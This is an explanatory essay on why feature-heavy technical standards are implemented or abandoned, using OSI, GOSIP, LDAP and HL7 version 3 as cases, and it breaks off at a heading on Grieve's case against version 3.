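# Whether developers implement or abandon detailed, feature-heavy technical standards

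## What it takes to implement a standard, and what each added feature costs

A technical standard is a published document that sets requirements for products, software or organisations. Standards specify things like the width of a storage rack, the way a web browser asks a server for a page, and the checks that a company runs on its own management. Most exist so that things made by different people work together, or so that buyers and regulators can rely on a minimum level of quality. *The Standard Problem* (Coiera, 2023) describes a standard as a common model that people agree on in advance, giving up some choice in the expectation of easier co-operation.

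Technical standards range from a few pages to thousands of pages with hundreds of features. Developers have implemented some of the long ones in full, built only parts of others, and dropped several for a simpler rival. The reasons for these different outcomes now matter in practice for artificial intelligence, where governments and standards bodies are drafting detailed safety requirements. Complexity partly explains the outcomes because it makes a standard more costly to implement, but developers may have good reason to implement a costly standard or reject an inexpensive one.

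### Terms and stages

Suppose a group of software companies publishes a standard for calendar invitations, so that an invitation from one company's app opens in another's. An *implementer* is anyone who must turn the standard into working code, a product or an organisational practice. In this example, the implementers are the makers of calendar apps. The standard requires every app to handle a title, a date and a start time, which are its *mandatory features*. Repeating events, reminders and attachments are *optional features*, which an app can omit and still conform. *Conformance* means meeting every mandatory requirement, so an app that garbles start times does not conform, however many optional features it supports.

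A *subset* is the part of the standard that a company builds, whether or not the standard's authors approve. A *profile* is a subset with its options fixed, published so that implementers choose the same one. For example, an association of schools would be writing a profile if it published a note requiring apps for parents to handle repeating events and leave out attachments and reminders. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have long used this distinction. ISO/IEC (1990) contrasted base standards, which offer options for each application to select from, with profiles, which define subsets.

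A standard can stall at any of five stages: publication, implementation in code, deployment (when manufacturers or IT departments install it and switch it on), use, and correct use, so that the repeating event appears on the right day in everybody's calendar. Three of these stages come from Thaler and Aboba (2008), in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, a memo for the Internet Architecture Board on why some protocols (rules by which computers exchange messages) spread. They count a protocol as a failure if it has no mainstream implementations, no deployment or no use. A device that supports the protocol but has it switched off does not count as deployment. Every new protocol fails all three tests at first, so they advise waiting five to ten years before judging it. Pemberton, in *Problems of Standards Implementation*, gives similar spans for two successful web standards: four to five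 years until acceptance for HTML4, the page language of 1997, and five for CSS1, the first language for styling pages.

Standards can go unimplemented for reasons other than length. Cargill (2011), in *Why Standardization Efforts Fail*, recalls a standard for the programming interface of Windows 3.x that the standards body ECMA published in December 1995. The market ignored it because Microsoft had already begun to replace Windows 3.x with Windows 95.

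The last stage is the hardest to see from outside. Folmer and Wu (2012), in *Semantic Standards Quality Measured in Practice*, examined SETU, a Dutch standard for exchanging data about temporary staff. They judged the standard fit for its purpose, but the systems that used it failed to work together because the implementations were poor. An organisation can also fail at this stage if it is certified to a standard that its staff do not follow.

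### What a feature costs

A feature makes work for its implementer at five points, starting with reading the text and deciding what it leaves open. Cargill remarks that the width of a 19-inch rack is hard to get wrong, whereas software standards almost always contain some ambiguity, usually because their writers left something out. Coiera adds that errors in a standard probably become more likely as it grows in size and complexity.

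Then a programmer writes the code. For something like a calendar reminder this may take an afternoon.

Each added feature makes testing take longer, because it must work alongside all the others. A calendar reminder, for example, has to fire when the event repeats, when the user crosses a time zone and when the organiser has moved the meeting. Ten features form 45 pairs to check, and an eleventh adds ten more.

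A feature that accepts data from strangers also adds a security risk, because it gives attackers another way in. Thaler and Aboba warn that a very popular protocol attracts attackers partly because some of its uses and extensions are less well understood and tested than the original protocol.

Maintenance continues for as long as the product is in use. Schmidt (2017), in *Best Practices for Technical Standard Creation*, points out that the old and new versions of a standard can both stay in use for many years after a revision, and tools often have to support both. Schmidt wrote the guide at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, after talking with more than a dozen people who had worked in standards bodies.

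Schmidt argues that making a feature optional does not spare those who do not want it. Two products can both conform to a standard and still have different capabilities, so buyers struggle to find out which products will work together. To be safe, some vendors build every option, including those that have little to do with their product's purpose. Making every feature mandatory removes the incompatibility, but then every vendor has to build all of them. *Optionality and Options*, guidance for people who write World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) specifications, says that too many options are the surest way to make a specification useless. Options make products harder to compare, complicate conformance tests and raise the chance that two implementations will not work together.

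### The arithmetic of options and requirements

A standard with *n* options allows 2ⁿ conforming variants if implementers can include or omit each option independently. Ten options allow 1,024 variants, and an eleventh doubles that number. Testing each variant of the ten-option standard with every other variant and with a copy of itself would require 524,800 pairings.

This count is often too high, because some combinations make no sense. For example, an option to move one date in a repeating series is useless in an app without repeating events. If the ten options came in two all-or-nothing bundles of five, only four variants would remain. Options with more than two settings raise the number, and ten options with three permitted settings each allow 59,049 variants. A profile cuts the number to one for those who follow it.

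The number of variants matters because an optional feature works only where both sides have it. If half of all products support an option, and each product's choice is independent, both sides support it in only a quarter of exchanges (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). A task that needs three such options works less than 2% of the time. These figures depend on the assumption of independence. Two companies that build on the same free code library will have the same options, which raises the chance that both support a given option from 0.25 to 0.5. If the market has split into two camps that made opposite choices, the chance of a match between the camps is zero. Egyedi and Hudson (2005), in *A standard's integrity can it be safeguarded?*, argue on these grounds that a compatibility standard loses much of its value once implementers extend it or build it selectively, since conforming products may no longer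 work together.

Strict conformance becomes harder as a standard adds mandatory requirements, even for an organisation that does nearly everything right. An organisation with a 99% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, has an 82% chance of meeting all of 20 requirements (0.99²⁰) and a 37% chance of meeting all of 100 (0.99¹⁰⁰). To have a 90% chance of meeting all 100, it would need to meet each one about 99.9% of the time.

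This calculation also assumes that failures are independent, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. Failures may cluster, because a well-run organisation meets every requirement and a careless one misses many. If all failures fell on the same 1% of organisations, full conformance would be 99% however long the list. Or failures may rarely occur together, for instance where a team with a fixed budget meets one requirement by neglecting another. If no organisation ever missed more than one, full conformance would be 80% for 20 requirements and zero for 100. So the 82% figure is fairly safe, but the 37% figure could be anywhere from 0 to 99%. The calculation also counts a missing signature the same as a missing safety test.

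### The implementer's decision

An implementer who considers a feature has to ask who else will support it. Call the benefit *b* if every counterpart supports the feature, the share of counterparts that do so *s*, and the cost over all five steps *c*. The feature pays when

*b* × *s* > *c*,

or, put differently, when the share of supporters exceeds *c*/*b*. Say that repeating events would earn a calendar company 100,000 euros a year if every other app had them, and that they cost 30,000 euros a year to build and maintain. The threshold is 30%. If only 10% of other apps support the feature, it brings in 10,000 euros and the company loses 20,000 by building it, so it does not. Its competitors do the same sum. The share stays at 10%, or shrinks when the few supporters tire of the upkeep. Had the share started at 40%, the sum would have come out in favour, and each new supporter would have made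 the case stronger for the next. The same feature at the same price can end up everywhere or nowhere.

Pemberton, who chaired two W3C working groups, saw this among browser makers and described it as a vicious circle: "no demand - no implementation - no demand". Added complexity makes the circle harder to break because it raises *c*. If the feature in the example cost 60,000 euros, 60% of the other apps would have to support it before it paid for itself. Making a feature optional lowers the *s* a company can expect, because a conforming counterpart may not have the feature.

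Some features benefit their first adopter regardless of what others do, which adds a term to the left side of the inequality that does not depend on *s*. The standard example is network address translation, which lets several devices in a home share one internet address. A household could install it without asking anyone and benefit immediately. A government can also change the inequality with money or penalties. Thaler and Aboba mention a Japanese incentive programme for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing protocol. But mandates don't guarantee adoption. Several governments backed the OSI network protocols, which are the best-known failure of a large standard.

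Thaler and Aboba are wary of the chicken-and-egg explanation. They see missing implementations as a symptom, caused by someone between implementation and use gaining too little. That seems right for a feature that could have benefited its first adopters but did not. When a feature is useful only if others support it too, low support is surely also a cause, and can make a worthwhile feature fail.

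### Where simplicity stands among the causes of success

RFC 5218, a memo by Thaler and Aboba, is the most direct attempt to explain what makes a protocol catch on. They call a protocol successful if it meets its original goals and is widely deployed, and "wildly successful" if it far exceeds those goals in purpose, scale or both. Their model case is HTTP, which carries web pages. Programmers later used it for web services and for getting traffic through firewalls, on a scale that nobody had planned for.

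The memo names seven factors in initial success. The benefit must outweigh the cost, preferably for each organisation that has to change something. Early adopters must gain even while the rest of the internet does not take part, which the memo calls incremental deployability. Free code, freedom from patents and other restrictions, an open specification and an open process for maintaining it all help. The seventh factor is good technical design, which includes simplicity, modularity and robustness. According to the memo, "good technical design has minimal impact on initial success compared with other factors". For wild success, the memo adds that others must be able to extend the protocol, that it must have no built-in limit near its planned scale, and that it must withstand attack well enough.

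Their cases support this. WEP, the first encryption scheme for wireless networks, used its cipher incorrectly but spread anyway, because nothing else was available and each network could turn it on independently. IPX, a networking protocol from Novell, arguably had a better initial design than IPv4, which the internet still runs on, but IPv4 came with open code. The Wireless Application Protocol, an early attempt to bring the web to mobile phones, required patent royalties, special equipment at the phone company, and a $27,000 entrance fee from those who wanted a say in its maintenance. Developers also complained that it contained too little detail for products to work together, which is the opposite of the usual criticism of large standards.

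A simple design still helps when it lowers *c* or lets someone benefit without waiting for others. Thaler and Aboba recommend narrowing a protocol's purpose, as one strategy for getting it adopted, because this reduces complexity and therefore cost. Multicast, which sends one stream of data to many receivers, has done far better within a single network link than across the whole internet, where every router on the path had to support it.

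The memo relies on eight case studies chosen to illustrate its factors, and none isolates the effect of the number of features. *Do semantic standards lack quality?* (Folmer, Oude Luttighuis and van Hillegersberg, 2011) reports a somewhat larger role for design. In its survey of 48 developers of 34 data-exchange standards, 60.4% agreed that design choices had influenced adoption, although several added that other things mattered more, such as the backing of a dominant company. The respondents were people who write standards, and implementers might have answered differently.

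### How implementations go wrong, and what drafters can do

Even a willing implementer can end up with a product that does not work with others. In *Difficulties implementing standards*, Egyedi and Dahanayake (2003) looked for the reasons in OSI, the document languages SGML and XML, and UML, a notation for software diagrams. Their taxonomy of causes includes errors, ambiguities, inconsistencies and parallel options in the standard, as well as functional deviations. In the calendar standard, a wrong formula for leap years would be an error, and "next Friday" would be ambiguous. Two chapters that start the week on different days would be inconsistent, and permission to write times in either local or Greenwich time would create parallel options. An app would deviate if its maker decided that reminders should behave differently. Most of these causes originate with the drafters, and Egyedi and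 Dahanayake conclude that standards bodies should give implementability a higher priority. A later article, *Standard-compliant, but incompatible?!* (2007), draws on three case studies and a debate among experts and similarly concludes that writing a standard cannot sensibly be separated from implementing it when the aim is for products to work together.

The most useful advice Schmidt draws from such lessons is that the more varied the community a standard serves, the less detail it can prescribe. Hand surgeons could agree on a full record of a hand operation. If the record also had to satisfy oral surgeons, insurers and patients, it would be bloated, though everyone could still share a patient number. A group that needs more detail should define it in a separate standard or an agreed extension.

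Schmidt advises drafters to use both optional and required features sparingly. He also warns that a standard can overreach less visibly by prescribing how to use a data format as well as the format itself, which rules out other sound uses. He recommends starting with small standards that are useful alone and joining them up later. The common internet format for timestamps spread into all kinds of software partly because its drafters did not tie it to a larger scheme. All this is the considered opinion of practitioners, unsupported by counts of successes and failures, and Schmidt grants that standards of every size have succeeded.

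### Why committees add features all the same

Cargill, writing from long experience in standards work, explains why committees accept extra features despite the work they add. A company whose product nearly matches the draft, "except for a little bit extra", will join if the committee includes the extra. Each such deal is reasonable, but after ten of them the draft is bloated or unworkable. Sometimes a competitor deliberately adds requirements to delay a standard that would hurt it. Cargill recommends splitting the work. When three technologies for local computer networks deadlocked a committee at the engineers' association IEEE, Gary Robinson of the computer maker DEC got it to set up a separate group for each, and the family of standards that followed has more than 30 committees.

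Other features meet real needs that few people have. The W3C guidance accepts options that arise from hardware limits, differences in language or time zone, or dependence on other technologies. Most users would hardly miss Hebrew or Islamic dates in a calendar, but for some a calendar is useless without them, and an average over all users hides that need.

Drafters also worry that if they leave out a feature customers want, vendors will add it in their own ways, and that these versions may never be made compatible once millions of copies are in use. The fear has some basis, since Cargill describes companies that adopted a standard and then loaded it with private extensions to put their rivals at a disadvantage. But it also leads drafters to include options for needs that never arise. W3C therefore tells them to ask implementers whether they plan to build an option, and to consider removing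 it if nobody has built it. Schmidt prefers to reserve a marked place for later additions, with a rule that software skips any addition it does not recognise. HTTP has grown this way through its header fields. Such extension points need careful design and tight control, because a product that cannot work without its own additions is as incompatible as one that ignored the standard.

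## The OSI network protocols and TCP/IP

Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) was an attempt to write one complete set of standards that would let any computer exchange data with any other. Representatives of the British computer industry proposed it to ISO in 1977, and over the next decade the leading computer makers and many governments backed it. Over the same years, researchers working for the US Department of Defense developed TCP/IP, a less comprehensive set of protocols. By the mid-1990s the world had settled on TCP/IP, and the internet still runs on it.

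According to *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013), a history that draws on interviews with several participants, OSI's founders wanted to open up competition with IBM and the telephone monopolies. They complained that manufacturers designed their systems with little regard for connecting them to anyone else's. General Motors, whose dozens of plants and hundreds of suppliers had largely incompatible equipment, became a leading supporter of OSI in the 1980s.

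Charles Bachman, the American database specialist who chaired the ISO committee, divided communication into seven layers. The lowest deals with cables and signals. The third, the network layer, carries data across one or more networks to the right computer. The transport layer above it lets the two computers exchange data reliably, and the seventh layer holds applications such as email and file transfer. Separate committees could then write the standards for different layers. ISO published the seven-layer model in 1984, and standards for transport, email, directories, network management and many other functions followed.

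### Two networks and five kinds of transport

The committees disagreed most sharply over how a network should carry data. IBM and the telephone companies wanted *virtual circuits*. A computer asks the network for a connection, as a caller dials a number, and the network carries the data along that connection until one side hangs up. Many computer scientists preferred *datagrams*, separate packets that each carry a full address and travel independently. The receiving computer puts them in order, and the sender resends any that go missing. TCP/IP works this way. The dispute was partly commercial, because virtual circuits resembled the business that the telephone monopolies already ran and wanted to protect.

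The ISO group leaned towards datagrams, but it had allied itself with the CCITT, the international standards body for telecommunications, where telephone engineers dominated. Neither side gave way, so they agreed to include both designs, which Russell says increased OSI's size and complexity.

The transport layer then had to work over networks of very different quality. ISO's draft transport standard (1984) runs to more than 145 pages for this one layer and defines five classes of transport. Class 0 adds very little and relies on the network to deliver data intact. Class 1 can recover when the network reports a failure, class 2 lets several conversations share one network connection, and class 3 does both. Class 4 also detects losses that the network does not report, using checksums, timers and retransmission.

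The drafters called these options "essential" because the same standard had to serve many applications over many kinds of network. They conceded that a minimally conforming product would not suit every circumstance, and asked anyone citing the standard to state which options they meant. They also conceded that nobody could verify a product completely, because there were too many valid message sequences. The draft contained conformance requirements but no tests.

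Two network services and five transport protocol classes could have made ten combinations. A later edition of the standard, published by the CCITT's parent organisation (ITU, 1995), allows only class 4 to run over datagrams, which leaves six. Independent options can produce thousands of variants, but even six combinations were enough to make some conforming products incompatible.

Suppose a hospital buys an OSI email system designed for the telephone companies' public networks. It uses transport class 0 over X.25, the CCITT's virtual-circuit standard. One of the hospital's suppliers buys an OSI email system for its office network, which uses class 4 over datagrams. Both products conform to OSI and implement the same email standard. When the supplier sends an order confirmation, its computer transmits an addressed datagram, but the hospital's computer expects a request to open a circuit and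 cannot interpret it. OSI allowed the caller to propose one or more transport classes and the other side to pick one, but the proposal has to travel over the network layer, where the two systems are incompatible, so it never arrives. A third machine that supports both combinations could relay the mail, but someone would have to buy and run it.

### GOSIP, a profile with a purchasing rule

Profiles were supposed to prevent such failures. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a workshop where implementers agreed on the details of the OSI protocols they would build, and published a new version of their agreements each year. Federal agencies used these agreements to write the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP), whose first version dates from 1988.

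The second version of NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991) sets transport class 4 over OSI's datagram protocol, CLNP, as the main route for data, so any two federal systems that followed the profile would have at least this combination in common. Public email services were an exception because they accepted only class 0 and X.25. Federal agencies that wanted to use public mail therefore needed both combinations, so the mismatch in the hospital example did arise in practice. The profile itself also began to accumulate options, as the second version added a virtual-circuit network service and a simpler transport service.

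From 15 August 1990, federal agencies had to specify GOSIP when they bought networking products with functions equivalent to those it covered. Governments elsewhere also supported OSI. According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), almost all of them actively opposed the internet, which they saw as a non-standard American technology.

The mandate came with a NIST testing policy, set out in *GOSIP Conformance and Interoperation Testing and Registration* (Nightingale, 1991), that covered both conformance to the profile and whether products worked together. Tests for the additions in version 2 were still being developed, so the contracting officer had to make vendors substantiate their claims in the meantime. Products did pass, as shown by the separate GOSIP volume in NIST's *Validated Products List* (1995). However, these checks did not establish whether agencies switched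 the products on.

The rule required federal agencies to buy OSI capabilities "in addition to any other requirements". NIST assured them that they need not abandon their favourite networking products, and they could go on buying other protocols, including proprietary ones, for the indefinite future. Agency heads could also waive the rule if it would harm the agency's mission or impose a major cost that savings elsewhere in government did not offset. *GOSIP overview*, a technical report in the Department of Energy's archive, describes the rule as much stronger than it was, calling it a mandate to use OSI protocols throughout all federal network services and products.

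An agency could therefore comply with the rule without changing its network. It required OSI in its request for bids, and the winning vendor supplied computers with both TCP/IP and a tested OSI package. The contracting officer recorded that the purchase met the standard. The network manager, whose users needed to reach people already on TCP/IP, then configured TCP/IP and left the OSI software unused.

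When NIST proposed ending the mandate, the trade publication Tech Monitor reported that, according to observers, most of the OSI technology bought under it "was simply left in its wrapping". The observers are anonymous and the article gives no count, so the true share is unknown, but the wording of the rule makes their account plausible. GOSIP products had reached the implementation stage and then stalled at deployment.

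In early 1994, a federal panel called for an end to the requirement that agencies specify GOSIP, and the government dropped it the following year. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) announced a revision that agencies could use immediately. It made testing voluntary and let agencies choose other open standards, including those of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TCP/IP. NIST later explained that no single solution could meet the agencies' networking needs.

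The US government had been more effective at getting people to use TCP/IP. On 1 January 1983 the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, stopped supporting the older protocol on its network, the ARPANET. Its contractors had to run TCP/IP or lose their connection, so buying the software without using it was not enough. ARPA also controlled the network and paid for the research done on it, which gave it far more leverage than NIST had over the whole federal government. Still, GOSIP lacked what would have mattered most to users, a reason to run OSI. It mainly secured purchases, although a mandate can also secure use, as a later one for health data did.

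### From X.500 to LDAP

Part of OSI did come into wide use after a few engineers stripped it down. X.500, OSI's directory standard, describes a kind of telephone book that many organisations maintain jointly. Each person or organisation has an entry with attributes such as a surname and a telephone number. The entries form a tree, for instance from country to university to member of staff, and servers in different places each hold part of it. If a server can't answer a query, it either forwards the query to another server or refers the user's program to that server.

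To query an X.500 directory, a program had to use the Directory Access Protocol (DAP), which ran on top of OSI's other layers. Howes (1995) noted in *The Lightweight Directory Access Protocol* that most applications left much of DAP unused and that PCs and Macintoshes had difficulty running it. Those machines often came with TCP/IP.

Two groups independently built simpler ways to access X.500 directories, according to Nexor's *Prehistory of LDAP*, a first-hand account. One was Howes's project at the University of Michigan. Both groups submitted their designs to the IETF, which agreed to merge them into what became the Lightweight Directory Access Protocol (LDAP). *X.500 Lightweight Directory Access Protocol* (Yeong, Howes and Kille, 1993), published as RFC 1487, defined the protocol. It described LDAP as a complement to DAP, meant to lower the "cost of entry" to X.500.

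They removed or simplified several things:

- LDAP runs directly over TCP, without OSI's session and presentation layers.
- X.500 has separate operations for reading one entry and for listing the entries below it. LDAP handles both through its search operation.
- LDAP writes names and most values as ordinary text, where X.500 uses nested data structures.
- A program using LDAP receives only an answer or an error. The LDAP server follows any referrals to other servers on the program's behalf.
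- LDAP leaves out digital signatures on requests and results. It offers a plain password or Kerberos, a system for proving identity over a network, and omits X.500's authentication with public keys.

The tree of entries and the naming scheme stayed. So did the operations for adding, deleting, changing and renaming entries, and the search filters were as powerful as before. Apart from security, users gave up few functions. Programmers gained a great deal, as Howes found when he compared his LDAP software with an established implementation of DAP:

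| Measure | DAP | LDAP |
|---|---:|---:|
| Semicolons in the client code (roughly, statements) | 46,746 | 1,989 |
| "If" statements (roughly, paths through the code) | 9,369 | 568 |
| Size of the same directory program, in bytes | 1,484,568 | 334,552 |
| Size of a simple search request, in bytes | 237 | 105 |
| Time for a search returning one entry, in milliseconds | 32 | 41 |

The LDAP code had about a twenty-third as many statements. Searches took slightly longer because they passed through an extra server, which translated them into X.500 requests. Howes was comparing his own work with somebody else's, and he called such code comparisons "anecdotal at best", since programmers differ in skill and purpose. Style alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Howes did not separate how much of the reduction came from dropping OSI's layers and how much from dropping directory features, but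 the short list of lost functions suggests that the features accounted for the smaller part. A standard can require a lot of code because of how it expresses its features, as well as how many it has.

Some of the complexity also moved to the server. Michigan's LDAP server still contained a full set of OSI protocols so that it could communicate with X.500, but a site had to install this software only once, and desktop programs could do without it.

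The Michigan group gave its code away, including a library that let programmers query a directory in a few lines. Developers wrote programs for Macintosh, Windows and Unix, as well as gateways from the web, and several vendors built the code into their products. X.500 itself benefited less. Howes called its deployment on the internet "disappointing" and partly blamed its servers, because a site that wanted to publish its own data over LDAP first had to set up a full X.500 service. His group therefore began writing an LDAP server with its own database, which made X.500 servers unnecessary for many sites. Those sites could now start with a small directory of their own and benefit from it whether or not anybody else had one, a property Thaler and Aboba call incremental deployability.

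LDAP soon grew. *Lightweight Directory Access Protocol (v3)*, a 1996 draft by Wahl, Howes and Kille, included "important features" of later X.500 editions, allowed servers to return referrals to the user's program, and let search results arrive in pages. By then people were already using the smaller version, so each addition went to an existing group of implementers, whereas X.500's designers had asked for the whole package at the start.

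### Was complexity the reason?

LDAP's designers simplified OSI's directory protocol and also moved it onto TCP/IP, so LDAP's success doesn't establish that OSI failed because it was complex. Several other explanations also fit the wider contest between OSI and TCP/IP.

Besides complexity, the strongest explanation for OSI's loss to TCP/IP is probably that TCP/IP code was free. ARPA and the Defense Communications Agency paid researchers to put TCP/IP into popular operating systems, including the University of California's Berkeley version of Unix, so anyone who ran such a system already had the protocols. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, told Russell that a computing manager had to choose between something free that one simply loaded and something "much more complete, much more elaborate" that was expensive. In his comparison, complexity matters mostly through its effect on price.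 Only the people who write the code have to deal with a difficult specification, so a free and reliable OSI implementation in every copy of Unix might have made the five transport classes a minor nuisance.

TCP/IP's installed base also mattered. In *OSI*, a post to an internet history mailing list, Chiappa (2013) replied to Russell's article, which he found accurate on the whole but too focused on the standards process. He stressed TCP/IP's head start, since a network is worth more to each user when it reaches more people. By the time GOSIP became compulsory, the internet had been running on TCP/IP for more than seven years. The share of counterparts using each protocol, a factor in the implementer's decision described earlier, favoured TCP/IP before most OSI products existed.

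OSI's supporters knew that it was late. Brian Carpenter, one of its advocates, gave a talk in 1989 titled "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation. Two years later Louis Pouzin, the French engineer whose datagram design had influenced both camps, wrote that governments and companies kept recommending OSI although TCP-based products were easier and quicker to install. OSI was late partly because its committee was formed three years after Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published the design behind TCP/IP in 1974. Most of the remaining delay came from procedure. Each standard passed through four stages of drafting, hundreds of engineers attended the meetings, and delegates argued over the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply".

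The effects of OSI's complexity and its delays are hard to separate, because added features gave the delegates more to argue about and their arguments led to still more features. The managers of the internet's government-funded backbone kept commercial traffic off it until 1992, which gave OSI a commercial opening that its backers failed to use. Businesses could run TCP/IP on their own networks in the meantime, and Pouzin's remark suggests that many found this good enough.

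The price of ISO's standards seems a weaker explanation. ISO sold them on paper, one copy at a time, whereas companies could implement the internet protocols for free. The price cannot have deterred IBM or General Motors, but it may have put off students and university programmers, the sort of people who wrote free network software.

Vendor interests did more damage to OSI than its extra options did. IBM had its own network architecture to sell, and its delegates steered the OSI discussions in its favor. John Day, a computer scientist in the US delegation, recalled that IBM exploited other members' quarrels and "played them like a violin". Russell concludes that openness was OSI's fatal flaw, because the rules let every interested party take part, including those who gained from delay. On this view, the extra options mostly resulted from a conflict over who would control the market.

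OSI also has its defenders. According to *History of OSI*, a set of university lecture slides (Caffarena, 2017), OSI veterans emailed Russell to complain about how he had portrayed it in a 2006 history. In his more sympathetic 2013 article, Russell credits OSI with training a generation of network engineers and criticises the internet community for dismissing its technical ideas out of prejudice. His main example is a meeting in July 1992, when the internet's leaders, worried about the limits of its addressing and routing, recommended that engineers consider parts of OSI. The engineers revolted and replaced those leaders.

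In *OSI*, a message to the same mailing list, Crocker (2013) calls this a gross mischaracterisation. He sat on the IETF's steering group at the time and thought CLNP, OSI's datagram protocol, had a reasonable chance against the other candidates. He says the engineers rebelled because the leadership had picked CLNP before the evaluation was finished. In neither account is complexity the cause of the revolt. There had also been official plans for the two systems to coexist. Cerf and Mills (1990), in *Explaining the Role of GOSIP*, discussed how the IETF would integrate OSI into the internet.

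GOSIP partly tests whether incompatible options were the main obstacle to OSI's adoption. If they were, a profile that fixed the main options should have led to wide use within the federal government, and apparently it did not. But GOSIP left most of the programming work in place, so it is little help in judging how much OSI's size hindered adoption. The best explanation is that complexity made OSI later and more expensive, and that these handicaps were decisive because TCP/IP had free code and existing users. OSI might well have survived despite its incompatible options if its rival had been as late and expensive.

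### What survived

Several pieces of OSI outlived the rest. The seven-layer model remains a standard way to teach networking, and LDAP, which is used for company directories, kept X.500's tree of entries. Many large operators now use IS-IS to route internet traffic inside their networks. Routers running this protocol share information about which links are working, then calculate the best paths. NIST's guide for GOSIP users listed IS-IS among the protocols to be added later. An operator can run it within its own network without waiting for anyone else, which probably helped it outlast other OSI protocols.

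X.509, the authentication part of the X.500 series, defines the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Browsers check one whenever they open a secure page, without a worldwide X.500 directory. The certificates use public-key cryptography, which LDAP's designers had left out of their first version along with other security features that few people used. In 1995, Howes acknowledged that LDAP lacked strong authentication, which the IETF was already considering for the next version.

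## Health data exchange: from HL7 version 3 to FHIR

Health Level Seven (HL7), a standards body founded in the United States and named after OSI's seventh layer, the application layer, writes standards for the data that hospital computers send each other. Version 2 spread widely, although it left many details unspecified. Version 3 was meant to fill those gaps with a single model of all health information, but its messages were little used outside large government projects. FHIR (pronounced "fire"), a simpler design that began as one man's proposal in 2011, was used far more widely, and the US government later made it compulsory for certified medical-records software.

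A hospital may run separate systems for the laboratory, the pharmacy, the wards and the accounts, often from different makers. When a doctor orders a blood test, the order has to reach the laboratory's computer, and the result has to return to the right patient's record in the right unit of measurement. Sending records to another hospital is harder because the two hospitals share fewer habits and codes, so the message has to contain more information.

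### Version 2 and what it leaves open

HL7 created version 2 in 1987, mainly for administration, logistics and finance inside hospitals, according to Spronk (2011), in *An explanation of HL7 version 3 in terms of HL7 version 2*. Its messages are lines of text in which vertical bars separate the fields. HL7's *Examples section of the v3Guide* includes one about an invented patient, Eve Everywoman, whose blood glucose is 182 milligrams per decilitre. It has four lines, for the header, the patient, the order and the result. The last one gives a code for the test, 1554-5, then its name, and ends like this:

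`182|mg/dl|70_105|H|||F`

These fields hold the value, the unit and the normal range, 70 to 105. H stands for "high" and F for "final". Spronk says programmers tend to learn version 2 from a few examples like this and some snippets of documentation.

A sender can identify a test with a code, a description and the code's coding system, but version 2 requires none of the three. A message that identifies the test only as "Glucose" is valid. HL7's own example gives the code 1554-5 but omits the coding system and puts more of the test's name in its place. A hospital that has worked with the laboratory for years will know that the code comes from LOINC, an international catalogue of tests, but a new partner has to ask. Some countries have therefore added their own rules. HL7 Australia's *Australian Diagnostics and Referral Messaging*, for instance, adapts version 2.4 to the country's test orders,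 results and referrals.

Version 2 also cannot express how medical events are connected. Spronk imagines a patient who has emergency surgery and receives two drugs after an ultrasound scan reveals a ruptured lung. A version 2 message can list these events, but it cannot record that the scan led to the diagnosis and the diagnosis to the surgery.

### One model for every message

HL7 started version 3 in the mid-1990s to make its standards consistent. Every message would derive from one abstract model, the Reference Information Model (RIM). In the RIM, anything that happens, such as a test or an operation, is an Act. People, organisations, places and materials are Entities, and an Entity can play a Role, such as that of patient. In its guide to version 3, HL7 describes how its committees got from these abstractions to a message like Eve's:

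1. They selected the classes, attributes and relationships that laboratories need and copied them into a model for that field.
2. From this they drew a smaller model for one family of messages, such as those that report results.
3. They turned the smaller model into a table that lists every element of the message in order.
4. From the table they derived an XML schema, a file that lets a computer check whether a message is valid.

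Each step could only narrow what the previous one allowed. Every attribute also had one of 42 data types. Even a reusable fragment of a message came with a lot of documentation. Oracle's reference page for the fragment that describes laboratory results, *A_ResultEvent (universal)*, links to five files, including a diagram, a spreadsheet and a schema.

In version 3, Eve's result has two wrappers, one for transmission and one for the event that triggered the message. She appears at two levels, as a patient with a hospital number and as a person with a name. Eight long numeric identifiers, all absent from the version 2 message, show who issued each reference number and which catalogue the test code comes from, so the receiver no longer has to guess that it is LOINC. The message is about six times as long as its version 2 counterpart, even though it leaves out Eve's address.

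HL7's guide breaks the exchange into nine steps. The sending program takes the result from its own database, converts it into a network of RIM objects, turns that into an XML tree, writes the tree out as text and transmits it. The receiving program unpacks the text, removes the wrappers and rebuilds the tree, interprets it, and stores the result in its own database. If neither database is organised like the RIM, programmers at both ends have to translate between their own database and the RIM.

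HL7 made a mistake in its own version 3 example. In the explanation, the laboratory sends the message to the system that placed the order, but the code labels the laboratory as the receiver. The version 2 example also has an error, a birth date with nine digits. One error in each example proves little, but swapped sender and receiver labels are easy to miss in nearly 3,000 characters of markup.

### Where version 3 took hold

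When version 3 became usable, several countries were starting national health-record programmes that needed more than version 2 could reasonably do, and version 3 was the only real alternative. In *FHIR HL7v3 comparison*, a forum discussion from about 2015, McKenzie recalls that Canada, the UK and the Netherlands all built electronic prescribing on version 3. He adds that the three systems would need a lot of conversion to work together, and that Canadian regions faced similar barriers. The countries had made different decisions, and adding even one new element to a message could make it incompatible with existing systems.

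McKenzie says that, apart from its document format, version 3 was almost entirely limited to large government-sponsored projects with plenty of money, time and influence. A government could pay the high cost of implementation and order enough other organizations to join, while a software company without such backing had to bear the cost and hope that others would follow. HL7 itself acknowledged in *Simplified V3 and CDA Communication* that technical complexity had deterred implementers, raised costs and limited take-up.

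McKenzie disclosed that he had worked as a version 3 consultant and was by then earning part of his living from FHIR. Peter Humphries, another participant in the discussion, disagreed with him. In his experience, the standard's complexity did not cause projects to fail, and many organisations chose version 2 or proprietary formats for reasons unrelated to technology.

The document format, the Clinical Document Architecture (CDA), came into much wider use than the messages. A CDA document, such as a discharge summary, combines text for a doctor to read with coded data for software to process. A hospital could therefore use one even if its software could not yet process the codes, which probably helped CDA spread. Hospitals in the United States still exchange a version of it.

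### Grieve's case against version 3

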